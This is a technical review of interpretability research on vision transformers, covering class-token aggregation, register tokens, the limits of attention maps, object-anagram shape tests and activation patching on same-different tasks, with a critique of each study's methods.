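Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, ran two tests on ViT-B/16, the base model with 12 layers and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In one, they left the class token out of layers 1 to 11, so the patches attended only to each other. At layer 12, they inserted a class token obtained by running the network with no patches. This token was the same for every image, so all the image information the classifier used had to reach it in layer 12.

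In the other test, they ran the network normally but, without further training, applied the final classifier to each patch token in turn instead of the class token.

| what the classifier reads | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| class token, unmodified network | 84.20% |
| class token, isolated until layer 12 | 78.61% |
| one patch token, average over positions | 75.75% |
| one patch token, best position | 80.16% |

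Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the class token captures global information mostly in the last layer, and that this layer works much like average pooling, except that it spreads the result to every token.

A third experiment supports the claim that features stay local until the last layer. For each feature, the experiment used the images that activated it most, with the patches where it was inactive blacked out. A growing share of the active patches was then blacked out as well. If each token responds only to its own patch, the number of active tokens should fall in proportion. It did so in every layer except the last.

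### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two studies mostly answer different questions. When the class token is isolated, the patches still exchange information in the first 11 layers, so by layer 12 the token for a dog's ear may already contain information about the tail. The 78.61 percent result therefore shows that a single layer is enough for the class token to collect most of what it needs from the patch tokens, but not that those tokens had remained separate until then. Testing that would require restricting attention between patches, as later experiments with rearranged patches do.

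Measurements by Raghu and colleagues also indicate that the class token changes late. They compared the size of the vector already in the residual stream with the size of what each sublayer adds to it. In the first half of the network, the class token passed through almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed a lot. In the second half, the pattern reversed. In these studies, patches begin to mix early and the class token collects the results later.

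The studies still differ over how late the class token gathers information from the patches. Ghiasi and colleagues showed that the network can manage when this happens only in the last layer, but not that it normally works this way. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when they kept the class token out of the first 11 layers, so its earlier contact with the patches probably helps. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because the patches had no class token to attend to in those layers, which never happened in training.

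How the class token reaches its final value also depends on the model. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared the class token in each layer with its final value in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the three smaller models, the class token changed abruptly in the last layer, consistent with Ghiasi and colleagues' account. In the giant model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, it changed gradually and had almost reached its final value one layer before the end.

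The results seem to conflict on whether an image can be classified from a single patch token. Raghu and colleagues found that linear probes trained on individual patch tokens classified images poorly, which they attribute to the tokens remaining local. Ghiasi and colleagues classified images from the same kind of token with 75.75 percent accuracy. The classifiers may explain the difference. Raghu and colleagues trained each probe on only ten images per class, while Ghiasi and colleagues reused a classifier that the network had learned together with its class token. If most of the variation in a patch token comes from its own patch, ten examples may be too few to find the class information, whereas a classifier that already has the right weights can extract it. A final patch token could then contain both local and global information. The two groups also used different models, so applying Ghiasi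 and colleagues' test to Raghu and colleagues' model would help settle the matter.

Training also affects where a vision transformer combines information. Raghu and colleagues trained some transformers to classify images from the average of all patch tokens, with no class token. In these models, a single token from the last layer classified images about as well as all of them pooled, and the tokens were less tied to their positions than in models with a class token.

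Neither study measured a two-by-two contrast, so neither shows where joint computation happens. Average pooling is additive, but feed-forward sublayers in earlier layers may already have combined information that attention gathered from different regions.

### Background patches that hold global information

Large vision transformers also store information about the whole image in some patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed that a few patch tokens had unusually large norms (vector lengths). These tokens occurred mainly in uninformative background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. CREATIS Myriad's 2025 summary of the paper reports that the norms formed two groups, separated at about 150. The large-norm tokens appeared at layer 15 of 40, only in the larger models and only after about a third of the training.

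Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what these outlier tokens contained. The probes were worse at recovering a patch's position and pixels from an outlier than from an ordinary token. But a classifier trained on one randomly chosen outlier per image was much more accurate than one trained on a randomly chosen ordinary token. The researchers suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the storage part of this hypothesis, but they don't show that the network later retrieves what it stored.

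Darcet and colleagues added several extra tokens, called registers, to the input to take over this role from the background patches. Registers don't correspond to any patch, and the model discards them at the end. Training with registers removed the outliers from the patches.

It is less clear how widespread the phenomenon is, partly because researchers define outliers differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. By that definition every model has outliers, whether or not they form a separate group, so counting them doesn't show how widespread the phenomenon is. That requires checking whether these tokens contain different information from the rest.

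The network doesn't need to use any particular place in the image for storage. The best evidence comes from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, in which Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) identified a small set of neurons that produce the large values in the outlier tokens. They redirected these values into an extra token while the model was running, without retraining it, and the model then performed about as well as one trained with registers.

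A network may therefore store combined information at a different position from the regions it came from. Suppose a dog stands in front of a clear sky, and one patch of sky has become a register. A probe on that token could detect the dog, and overwriting the token halfway through the network might change the answer, even though the sky's pixels contain no evidence of a dog. Someone who examined only the dog's patches could miss where the network stores the combined evidence. Finding out where the evidence came from requires changing regions of the input and measuring the effect on the token. The two-by-two contrast works for a register as well as for any other token.

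Some newer models use this deliberately. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a network that processes sequences of images, gives each image its own registers and uses them to exchange information between images. It also keeps the registers for later tasks instead of discarding them.

### Global and local features come apart

With registers, the patches look cleaner, and maps of the class token's attention have fewer bright spots in the background. People often read these maps as showing where the network found its evidence. Lappe and Giese tested whether this is justified in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer of the small and base models, the class token attended mostly to patches. In the large and giant models, it attended more to registers, although this varied a lot between images in the giant model.

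They then blocked the class token's attention to either the registers or the patches in the last layer, and compared the output with the normal one. In the two smaller models, the patch-only output was almost the same as the normal output by CKA. In the giant model the two were very different, and the register-only output was a closer match. A classifier trained on the normal output also did poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models. So in these models, most of the information that the last attention step adds to the class token comes from registers, where earlier layers had gathered it.

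In the giant model, removing the registers doesn't restore the link between patches and output. Without them, the class token's value from the previous layer still contributed far more to the final result than the patches did. Lappe and Giese therefore describe the class token as a kind of register. They suspect that very large models have enough capacity to finish the task before the last layer.

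Researchers also disagreed about whether high-norm tokens contain any information about the image. Haoqi Wang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that they do not, because these tokens are nearly identical across images. Lappe and Giese found the same for registers; the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few very large coordinates dominate this measure. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although their last two coordinates differ completely. Layer normalisation shrinks the very large coordinates before the attention step, and the network can discard them when it computes what to pass on. A cosine similarity close to 1 therefore doesn't rule out differences between images that the network can use.

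### Registers do not bring the class token back to the object

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that large norms are only a symptom. They computed the cosine similarity between each patch token and the class token. Their Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the most similar patch lies inside a box drawn around the object. For ResNets, which have no class token, they used the average over all positions instead.

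| training | ResNet | vision transformer | vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| images with captions | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| images only (DINO) | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |

Registers removed the large norms but did not raise the score. The DINO transformer's score was also low, even though it had no large norms. This is good evidence that large norms are not why background tokens resemble the class token.

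The chance that a randomly chosen patch lies inside the box is about equal to the box's share of the image, which can be large in ImageNet. A score in the forties therefore does not by itself mean that the class token resembles the background more than the object. The distribution of similarities in ViT-B/16 is stronger evidence, because background patches made up most of the highest values and object patches tended to have lower ones.

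Shi and colleagues also blacked out patches in the input. Removing the half of the patches whose tokens were most similar to the final summary did not reduce accuracy, and in ViT-B/16 removing such patches could even raise it slightly. Removing those with the least similar tokens reduced it sharply. The network thus hardly needed the pixels in the regions with the most similar tokens, which fits the idea that the background stores evidence from elsewhere. However, blacking out a patch tests whether the network needs its pixels, not whether it needs the token at that position. The network can still use that token, or it could store the information in another one. Overwriting the token in a middle layer would test whether the network needs it.

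Shi and colleagues call the underlying behaviour "lazy aggregation". In their view, a label for the whole image gives the network no reason to keep evidence in the patches it came from, and global attention lets the evidence spread into the many background tokens. They tested the role of attention by confining it to local windows in a small transformer. With windows in every layer, the Point-in-Box score rose from 50.1 to 59.8, but accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. With windows in only four layers, the score rose to 52.1 and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Global attention therefore contributes to the spread but helps with classification. Their remedy keeps global attention but builds the summary only from selected patches. It raised the score of the label-trained transformer from 42.7 to 55.1, still well below the ResNet's.

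### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight is only one factor in what a head moves between tokens. Each token j supplies a vector vⱼ, called its value, and the head's output for token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·vⱼ.

If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.18 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes almost three times as much. Researchers working on language models have proposed corrections for this. But even a large contribution carries no information about the image if it is the same for every image, and it may be redundant if other tokens supply the same information.

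Many visualisations of vision transformers ignore these differences. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mapped what the final output attends to by averaging the weights over all heads and multiplying the resulting matrices from layer to layer. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) also used averaged weights in *Vision Transformer Visualization* to trace how much of each patch is present in later tokens. In their mathematical analysis, they assumed that the value is the token itself. Such maps show where attention could carry information, but not how much arrives.

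In an extreme example from Lappe and Giese, the giant DINOv2 model with registers produced a clean, plausible attention map over the patches of one image. They used the map to compute the patches' contribution to the class token, then compared it with the full output of the attention step, including the registers. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the two vectors were practically unrelated. The map alone would not have revealed this mismatch, though most images gave less extreme results.

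Attention weights also can't show whether later layers use the information a head moves. The head's output may be small compared with what the residual stream already holds, or later layers may be insensitive to it. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation.

These limitations also apply to attention distance, which is an average distance weighted by attention. It also measures how far apart two tokens are, not how far the information has travelled. The class token and registers have no position, so the formula can't assign a distance to information that passes through them. If the token for a patch of sky has come to act as a register, a head that attends only to nearby patches can copy information about the whole image from it to a neighboring patch, and the measured distance will be only 16 pixels.

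## Recognising objects whose patches have been rearranged

A network that only adds up evidence from separate patches, as a BagNet does, can't tell apart two pictures made of the same patches. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) used this fact to test 86 pretrained networks. Each pair of test pictures, called an object anagram, shows two different animals made by rearranging the same 16 squares. The researchers then looked for the layers where the more successful networks take account of the arrangement.

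### Sixteen pieces, two animals

*Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023) introduced the method for making such pictures. The method uses a diffusion model, which learns to estimate the noise in a noisy picture, given that picture and a text description of what it should show. To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it.

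For an anagram, the model makes two estimates at every step. One is for the picture x as it stands, with a prompt for a wolf. For the other, the program rearranges the squares with a permutation π, and the model estimates the noise with a prompt for an elephant. The program then moves the elephant estimate back into the original arrangement and averages the two:

ε = ½·[ε(x, wolf) + π⁻¹(ε(π(x), elephant))].

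Each step therefore makes the picture a little more like a wolf in one arrangement and a little more like an elephant in the other. This works because the model is designed to remove noise that is independent and equally strong at every pixel, and rearranging the pixels preserves both properties. Geng and colleagues show that any orthogonal transformation, such as a flip or rotation of the picture, also preserves them.

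Doshi and colleagues used pictures of nine animals (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf). The prompts specify simple black paint on a grey background, so texture provides little information about which animal is shown. A 4-by-4 grid divides each finished picture, which is 256 pixels wide, into pieces of 64 by 64 pixels, much larger than a vision transformer's patches.

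### Counting pieces and adding by position

If a network scores each of the 16 pieces separately and adds the scores, both arrangements get the same total. The network therefore gives both pictures the same label, which can be correct for at most one of them.

The pictures the networks receive don't match exactly, because Doshi and colleagues crop each one to its central 224 by 224 pixels. This trims the outer pieces by 16 pixels, so a piece at the edge of one arrangement and in the middle of the other is incomplete in only one of them. In one passage they also mention rotating the pieces, although their definition only allows moving them. If some pieces were rotated, even a count of vertical edges could differ between the two pictures.

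A larger gap in the argument is that addition can succeed if the weights depend on position. Take a picture with only two pieces, A and B, and let positive numbers be evidence for a wolf and negative numbers evidence for an elephant:

| left piece | right piece | evidence from left | evidence from right | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | +1 | +1 | +2 (wolf) |
| B | A | −1 | −1 | −2 (elephant) |
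| A | A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | B | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This network labels both arrangements correctly, yet its two-by-two contrast is 0 − 2 − (−2) + 0 = 0. The contrast can't be calculated from an anagram pair, which consists of only the first two rows. To solve the pair, a network must be sensitive to where the pieces are, but it doesn't need joint computation.

Hybrid pictures could fill in the missing rows. An experimenter could take the left half from either the wolf or the elephant picture, and the right half from either, which gives the two originals and two hybrids. For each picture, the experimenter would subtract the network's elephant logit from its wolf logit. The contrast is the sum of these differences for the originals minus the sum for the hybrids. If the network adds up evidence by position, the contrast would be zero, apart from the effect of features that straddle the middle.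 Measuring the contrast layer by layer would also show where joint computation begins.

### The score and its resolution

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network labels both pictures correctly. A network that guesses independently among nine animals gets both right with a probability of 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. A network that only counts pieces would score zero, because it always gives the two pictures the same label.

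According to the appendix, there are 72 pairs, which is also the number of ordered pairs of different animals that can be chosen from nine. Each pair therefore counts for 1.4 percentage points. For a network that solves half of the pairs, the standard error is about 6 points, so its score is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. Two networks tested on the same pairs can be compared somewhat more precisely. If one network solves every pair that the other solves, it must solve six more for a two-sided sign test to give a p-value below 0.05, because 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. The smallest statistically significant difference is therefore about 8 points, and it is larger if each network also solves some pairs that the other misses.

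Doshi and colleagues later generated 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 networks again. With that many pairs, the standard error for a score of 50 percent falls to about 1.3 points. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the ranking as a whole is reliable, but the correlation is weak evidence for the order of networks only a few points apart.

### Results for 86 networks

The best scores came from vision transformers trained either on images alone, such as DINOv2, or on images with captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP.

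| network | trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score | pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images only | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| BagNet-33 | labels | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| BagNet-17 | labels | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet-9 | labels | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |

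SigLIP and the label-trained ViT-B/16 are the same kind of transformer, with the same patch size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved 39 more pairs, a difference far too large to be sampling error. This confirms that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of sensitivity to arrangement, as one would expect from the success of BagNets on photographs.

The reason for the gap is less certain. SigLIP learned from a large collection of web images, which presumably included many paintings, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. Doshi and colleagues also obtained the two networks' answers differently. They compared SigLIP's image vector with text prompts for the animals, but for ViT-B/16 they took the highest logit among the ImageNet classes that belong to each animal (eleven for lizards, three for elephants). Some of the 54 points could come from these differences.

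In reply to the concern about painting style, Doshi and colleagues say that even networks with poor scores can classify single anagram pictures. But a network that only counts pieces could also get one picture in every pair right, for an accuracy of 50 percent and a score of zero. A network with the same accuracy, but with independent errors on the two pictures in each pair, would score 25 percent. Comparing each network's score with its accuracy on single pictures would help distinguish difficulty with the painting style from insensitivity to arrangement.

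Training methods that increase shape bias had little or no effect on the score. Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on repainted images, networks trained to resist adversarial changes, and networks that keep only their most active units, and shape bias rose in all three cases. Across all the networks, shape bias shared only about 41 percent of its variance with the score (r = 0.64). Removing the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images, without changing the network, also raised shape bias about as much as training on repainted images did.

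The score predicted four other abilities better than shape bias did, including robustness to noise (r = 0.81 against 0.62) and reliance on the foreground instead of the background (r = 0.76 against 0.32). However, many of the 86 networks are different sizes of the same model, so they are not independent cases, and the correlations could arise because training on larger and more varied data improves all of these abilities at once.

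People saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of visual noise, and chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues say the best networks approach the human score, which they show as a line on a graph but don't state in the text. They call the experiment small and the result approximate.

### How position is encoded

Doshi and colleagues suggest that training objectives account for most of the difference between networks. DINOv2, for example, learns to give a small crop of an image the same representation as a much larger crop, which rewards it for relating parts to wholes. Training on captions might have a similar effect because a caption describes the entire image.

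But other versions of ViT-B/16, also trained with labels, did much better than the standard one. The standard version uses absolute encoding, which adds a separate learned vector for each position. A version with relative position encoding scored 38.89 percent, and one with rotary encoding scored 51.38 percent. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position, so the weight between two patches depends on the offset between them. Versions that combined rotary with absolute encoding, or used a variant called mixed rotary, scored between 48.61 and 52.77 percent, a difference of only three pairs.

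A network trained with labels can close about half of the gap to SigLIP. If these versions also used a better training recipe, some of the improvement could come from that.

These scores also make it less likely that networks solve anagrams by adding up evidence with fixed weights for each position. Such weights depend on where a patch is in the image, whereas relative and rotary encodings mainly provide the offsets between patches. If fixed weights were the usual solution, the version with a learned vector for every position should have had an advantage, but it had the lowest score.

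### Reading the seams

Rearranging the pieces creates new local features where they meet. An ear might form across the seam between two pieces in one arrangement and not in the other, so a network could solve anagrams by looking only at the seams. Doshi and colleagues tested this with the BagNets. About three quarters of BagNet-33's possible windows overlap at least two pieces, yet it solved only four pairs.

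A network that guessed would solve about 0.9 pairs on average, and four or more only about 1 percent of the time. BagNet-33 may therefore get a little information from the seams or the trimmed outer pieces, but clearly not enough to explain how SigLIP solved 56 pairs.

The control doesn't rule out larger features. A window 100 pixels wide can contain most of a head spread over two neighbouring pieces, and a network could add up evidence from such windows without representing the whole animal. Testing BagNets with windows of, say, 65, 97 and 129 pixels would show over what distance a network has to combine information before the score rises.

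Researchers who use anagrams with people face a similar difficulty, because two pictures with the same pixels can differ in outline and in the shapes their parts form, as well as in what they depict. The *eLife* editors who assessed *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* called its evidence solid but noted that remaining cues from the arrangement of parts could contribute to the effects the paper attributes to animacy.

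### Restricting attention to near or far patches

To find where the models use the arrangement of patches, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and in the standard ViT-B/16. They changed one block (a transformer layer) at a time, without further training. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within a radius of 1 or 2, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. In the other, it could attend only to patches beyond that radius. The class token could still attend to everything.

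Restricting attention to near patches in a middle block of DINOv2 changed the final class token considerably and sharply reduced the Configural Shape Score. The same restriction had less effect in early and late blocks. Restricting attention to far patches made little or no difference in any block. In ViT-B/16, restricting attention to near patches had a weaker effect. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond at least two patches are "necessary and sufficient" for the class token and the score.

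However, the two conditions remove very different numbers of connections. A radius of 2 contains 13 patches, so a patch in the middle of the image loses 243 of its 256 possible connections in the near-only condition and just 13 in the far-only condition. Attention in the near-only condition also averages over far fewer tokens than it did in training, which may disrupt the network regardless of how close those tokens are. To isolate the effect of distance, one could compare restricting each patch to its 13 nearest patches with restricting it to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole image.

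Two patches in DINOv2 cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of a piece, so in the near-only condition a patch near the left edge of a piece can't attend to the right edge. The score may therefore drop partly because the network no longer recognises the individual pieces, regardless of how they are arranged. A more specific test would permit attention only within pieces or only between them. The standard ViT-B/16 suits this test well because the seams in the cropped picture fall at pixels 48, 112 and 176, on the borders between its 16-pixel patches.

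The test is also limited to measuring the exchange between patches, because the unrestricted class token can still collect information from the whole image in every block. In the last block, that exchange can't affect the final class token, because the class token reads the patch tokens as they were when they entered the block. The architecture therefore guarantees one end of the U, at least for the class token's similarity. A disturbance in the blocks just before the last one has only a few steps to reach the class token.

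Restricting attention in an early block leaves many later blocks that can make the same connections. Some dip in the middle would be expected even if every block could carry information over long distances equally well. ViT-B/16 has the same number of blocks but a shallower dip, which suggests that a block's position doesn't fully explain the dip in DINOv2. However, ViT-B/16's score could fall by at most 17 pairs, compared with 44 for DINOv2, which may partly explain the difference.

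The experiments don't fully support the claim that long-range attention is "necessary and sufficient", because they change only one block at a time. The near-only results show that DINOv2 needs long-range attention in its middle blocks when the rest of the network is intact. The far-only results show that it can do without near attention in any single block, but the other eleven blocks can still provide it. Showing that long-range attention is sufficient would require removing near attention from all the blocks at once.

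Doshi and colleagues partly addressed compensation with a cumulative test on four sizes of DINOv2. They restricted attention to a radius of 2 in all the blocks before a chosen one, or in all the blocks after it, and compared the final class token with the normal one. As they restricted more blocks from the start, the similarity fell most steeply in the middle. They also point out that the curves for the two conditions cross there. The crossing is weak evidence by itself, because one curve falls from full similarity to that of a completely restricted network and the other rises between the same two values, so they have to cross somewhere. The steep drop is stronger evidence that wide exchange between patches matters most in the middle blocks, because it would not occur if every block contributed equally.

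### Shared pieces or shared category

The other test of location also applies to networks without attention. Doshi and colleagues compared a network's responses to 60 pairs of pictures of each of three kinds:

| pair | same pieces | same animal |
|---|---|---|
| anagram, such as a wolf and an elephant from one set of pieces | yes | no |
| a wolf and an elephant from different sets | no | no |
| two wolves from different sets | no | yes |

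They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's responses to the two images in a pair. The influence of the pieces is the similarity for anagram pairs minus the similarity for pairs that share nothing. The influence of category is the similarity for pairs showing the same animal minus the similarity for pairs showing different animals.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, which scored 77.78 percent, the network's responses were most similar for pairs of pictures with the same pieces. Just past the middle, responses became more similar for pairs showing the same animal than for pairs that shared neither animal nor pieces. In the later layers, they were also more similar for same-animal pairs than for same-piece pairs. By the end, sharing all 16 pieces had no effect on similarity. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67 percent, responses to pictures with the same pieces were the most similar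 in every layer, and category had only a slight effect in the last one.

This is good evidence that EVA-CLIP stops representing the pictures by their pieces, but weaker evidence about where it combines the pieces. A network could encode in an early layer that two pointed shapes lie above a long one, and only much later represent that arrangement as a wolf. The similarity between its representations of different wolves would then rise in the later layer, even though the network had combined the pieces well before.

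Across all the networks, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with the influence of category in the last layer and −0.70 with the influence of the pieces. Much of these correlations follows from how the score is defined, since a network that labels both wolves correctly will usually give them similar final responses. Doshi and colleagues point out that the correlation is even higher (0.94) among DINOv2 models, which were trained without labels and so were not pushed to form categories. But a linear classifier on DINOv2-B/14 reaches 84.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so the model's responses are organised by category anyway.

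The two explanations could be distinguished by training a probe to tell apart two shuffles of the same 16 pieces, neither of which shows an animal. The probe would then measure sensitivity to arrangement without relying on category. It should be tested on sets of pieces it has not seen, so that it can't rely on one particular piece in one place. If it succeeded in layers well before those where the similarity between wolves begins to rise, the middle layers would be where EVA-CLIP recognises the animal, not where it first combines the pieces.

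The agreement between the two tests is also looser than it appears, because the attention test used DINOv2-B/14 and ViT-B/16, while the layer-by-layer curves come from EVA-CLIP and ResNet-50. Running both tests on one network would show whether they identify the same layers. The overall results still fit the finding by Raghu and colleagues that patches mix extensively by about halfway through the network, before the class token changes much.

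### Follow-up work in 2026

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, again reports that the score collapses without contextual influences in the intermediate blocks. It comes from the same four researchers, so it is not an independent replication. It also reports that in networks with high scores, information about position stays intact into deeper layers while the content of each patch takes on more of its context. The abstract says that transformers trained with labels fail the test, which is hard to reconcile with the versions using rotary encoding that solved about half the pairs.

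*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a similar account of why DINOv2 handles whole shapes better than a transformer trained with labels. It separates the part of each token that depends on position from the part that depends on content, and finds that DINOv2 preserves an explicit spatial layout in its intermediate layers but the other network does not. Because the two networks were trained differently, comparing them can't show that the preserved layout causes DINOv2's higher score.

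The layers involved may depend on how a network encodes position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares two label-trained ViT-Bs, one with absolute position encoding and one with rotary. It runs each image with its patches in normal and in shuffled order, and copies internal values between the runs. With the patches shuffled, attention added spatial structure only in the first three blocks of the absolute version, but in the first eight of the rotary version, most of all in the fifth and sixth. This result concerns spatial layout, not object recognition, but it is a reason to repeat the attention test on the rotary versions of ViT-B/16, which differ from the standard one in both their scores and the depth at which they build up spatial layout.

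Networks with low scores may also contain more information about shape than they use. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could separate objects from their background by shape in most of the transformers tested, whether they were trained on labels, on images alone or on images with captions. In several, randomising the textures did not affect the probes. This result doesn't contradict the anagram scores, because separating an object from its background may need only the local shape of its outline. A probe trained on anagrams could test whether the intermediate layers also represent how the patches are arranged.

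## Comparing two objects in one image

A network could solve an object anagram by adding up evidence with weights that depend on position, so solving one doesn't prove that the network computes anything jointly. Judging whether two objects are the same does require joint computation. If each object is either red or blue, the answer is the negation of exclusive-or, and adding up separate evidence from the two objects can't produce it.

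Convolutional networks had trouble judging whether two objects in an image are the same. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which these networks learned the task for familiar kinds of images but did much worse when the images looked different. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on two versions of the task and examined layer by layer how the networks solved them.

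### Objects that fit the patches

In the simpler version, called discrimination, an image contains two objects on a white background. Each has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the correct answer is "same" only if both properties match. Every pixel's colour varies slightly at random, so the network can't just compare single pixels.

The relational version has two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. If the objects all had the same shape and could only be red or blue, the answer would be "same" exactly when the number of red objects was even, which is Minsky and Papert's parity problem for four squares.

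Lepori and colleagues aligned the objects with the patches. In the models with 16-pixel patches, each object is about 28 pixels wide and sits within a block of exactly four patches, with a small random shift. No patch contains parts of two objects, so they know which four tokens initially represent each object. They can then measure how much attention passes between objects, and replace part of one object's tokens with values from another object. Both the measurement and the replacement would be harder to define in an ordinary photograph, where many patches contain the edge of an object and some of what is behind it.

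### Scoring heads by object

The main model is CLIP ViT-B/16, which was pretrained to match images with captions. After fine-tuning, it reached 99.3 percent accuracy on new images from the discrimination task and 98.3 percent on the relational task.

To score an attention head, Lepori and colleagues calculated the proportion of attention from each object's patches that went to patches outside that object, leaving out the class token. The highest proportion among the objects in an image was the score for that image. For example, if one object's patches send 30 percent of their attention outside the object and the other's send 50 percent, the image's score is 0.5. They then averaged the scores over 1,000 images. A head with an average near 0 is local, and one with an average near 1 is global.

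Unlike attention distance, this score doesn't depend on how far apart the patches are. A head that connects diagonally opposite patches of one object counts as local even though it spans about 23 pixels, while a head that connects adjacent patches of two neighbouring objects counts as global even though it spans only 16 pixels.

In CLIP, most heads were local in the first half of the network and global in the second. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, attention within an object peaked at layer 3 in both tasks. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task and at layer 5 in the relational task. In the relational task, attention between the pairs peaked after that. Lepori and colleagues call the first part of this sequence the perceptual stage and the second the relational stage. The peaks are based only on the head with the highest value in each layer,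 so they don't show what most heads do.

After layer 6, nearly all the attention leaving the object tokens went to the background. A global score in the late layers therefore doesn't mean the objects attend to each other. Lepori and colleagues suggest that some background tokens act as registers, which would fit the outlier tokens Darcet and colleagues found.

### Swapping one object's colour

Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find out what information the object tokens contain and whether the network uses it. This form of activation patching, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, can replace one property of an object even if no single unit represents that property.

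One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a small network that tests whether two bits, a and b, are both 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we run it with a = 0 and b = 1, and want to replace only a with the value from a second run in which both bits are 1. If h₁ represented a, copying h₁ from the second run would change the answer to yes. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still no, because each unit mixes both bits. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers (a, b). Copying the first rotated coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the answer changes to yes.

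A vision transformer has 768 coordinates per token instead of two, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. To look for colour at a given layer, the procedure is:

1. Take a base image with an orange cross and a brown cross, for which the correct answer is "different".
2. Take a source image that contains a brown object and for which the answer is also "different".
3. Rotate the tokens of the orange cross and of the brown source object, copy a selected set of coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
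4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the answer changes to "same".

Gradient descent searches for the rotation and the set of coordinates that make the swap work most often. Lepori and colleagues then tested both on new pairs of images. They also ran the reverse case, in which a new colour should change "same" to "different". In the discrimination task, the base and source images have the same answer, so copying the source's answer would fail. The researchers also shuffled the source object's four tokens during training, so the swap could work reliably only if each token contained information about the whole object.

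In CLIP's early layers, colour and shape could each be swapped without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, swaps in the object tokens worked no better than chance. Control swaps that used values from the wrong object in the source image also failed to beat chance.

A successful swap at layer 3 shows that at least part of the comparison happens after that layer, because the effect of the new colour depends on the colour of the other object. The failure at layer 5 is harder to interpret, because the object's tokens may still contain its colour, but other tokens may already have copied the old one. In discrimination, swaps stopped working before attention between the objects peaked at layer 6, so some of the exchange probably happened before the peak, which makes the peak an unreliable sign of where the comparison begins.

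### Does the network use the subspace?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can have the predicted effect without revealing how the network normally works. Their simplest example takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃,

which is always x. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Now take a run with x = 1 and patch it from a run with x = 5, but only along the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has exactly the effect one would expect if this direction carried x, but it works by switching on a unit that is never active in normal operation.

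Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Patching along one direction inside a feed-forward sublayer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the sublayer's output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole sublayer slightly strengthened the preference.

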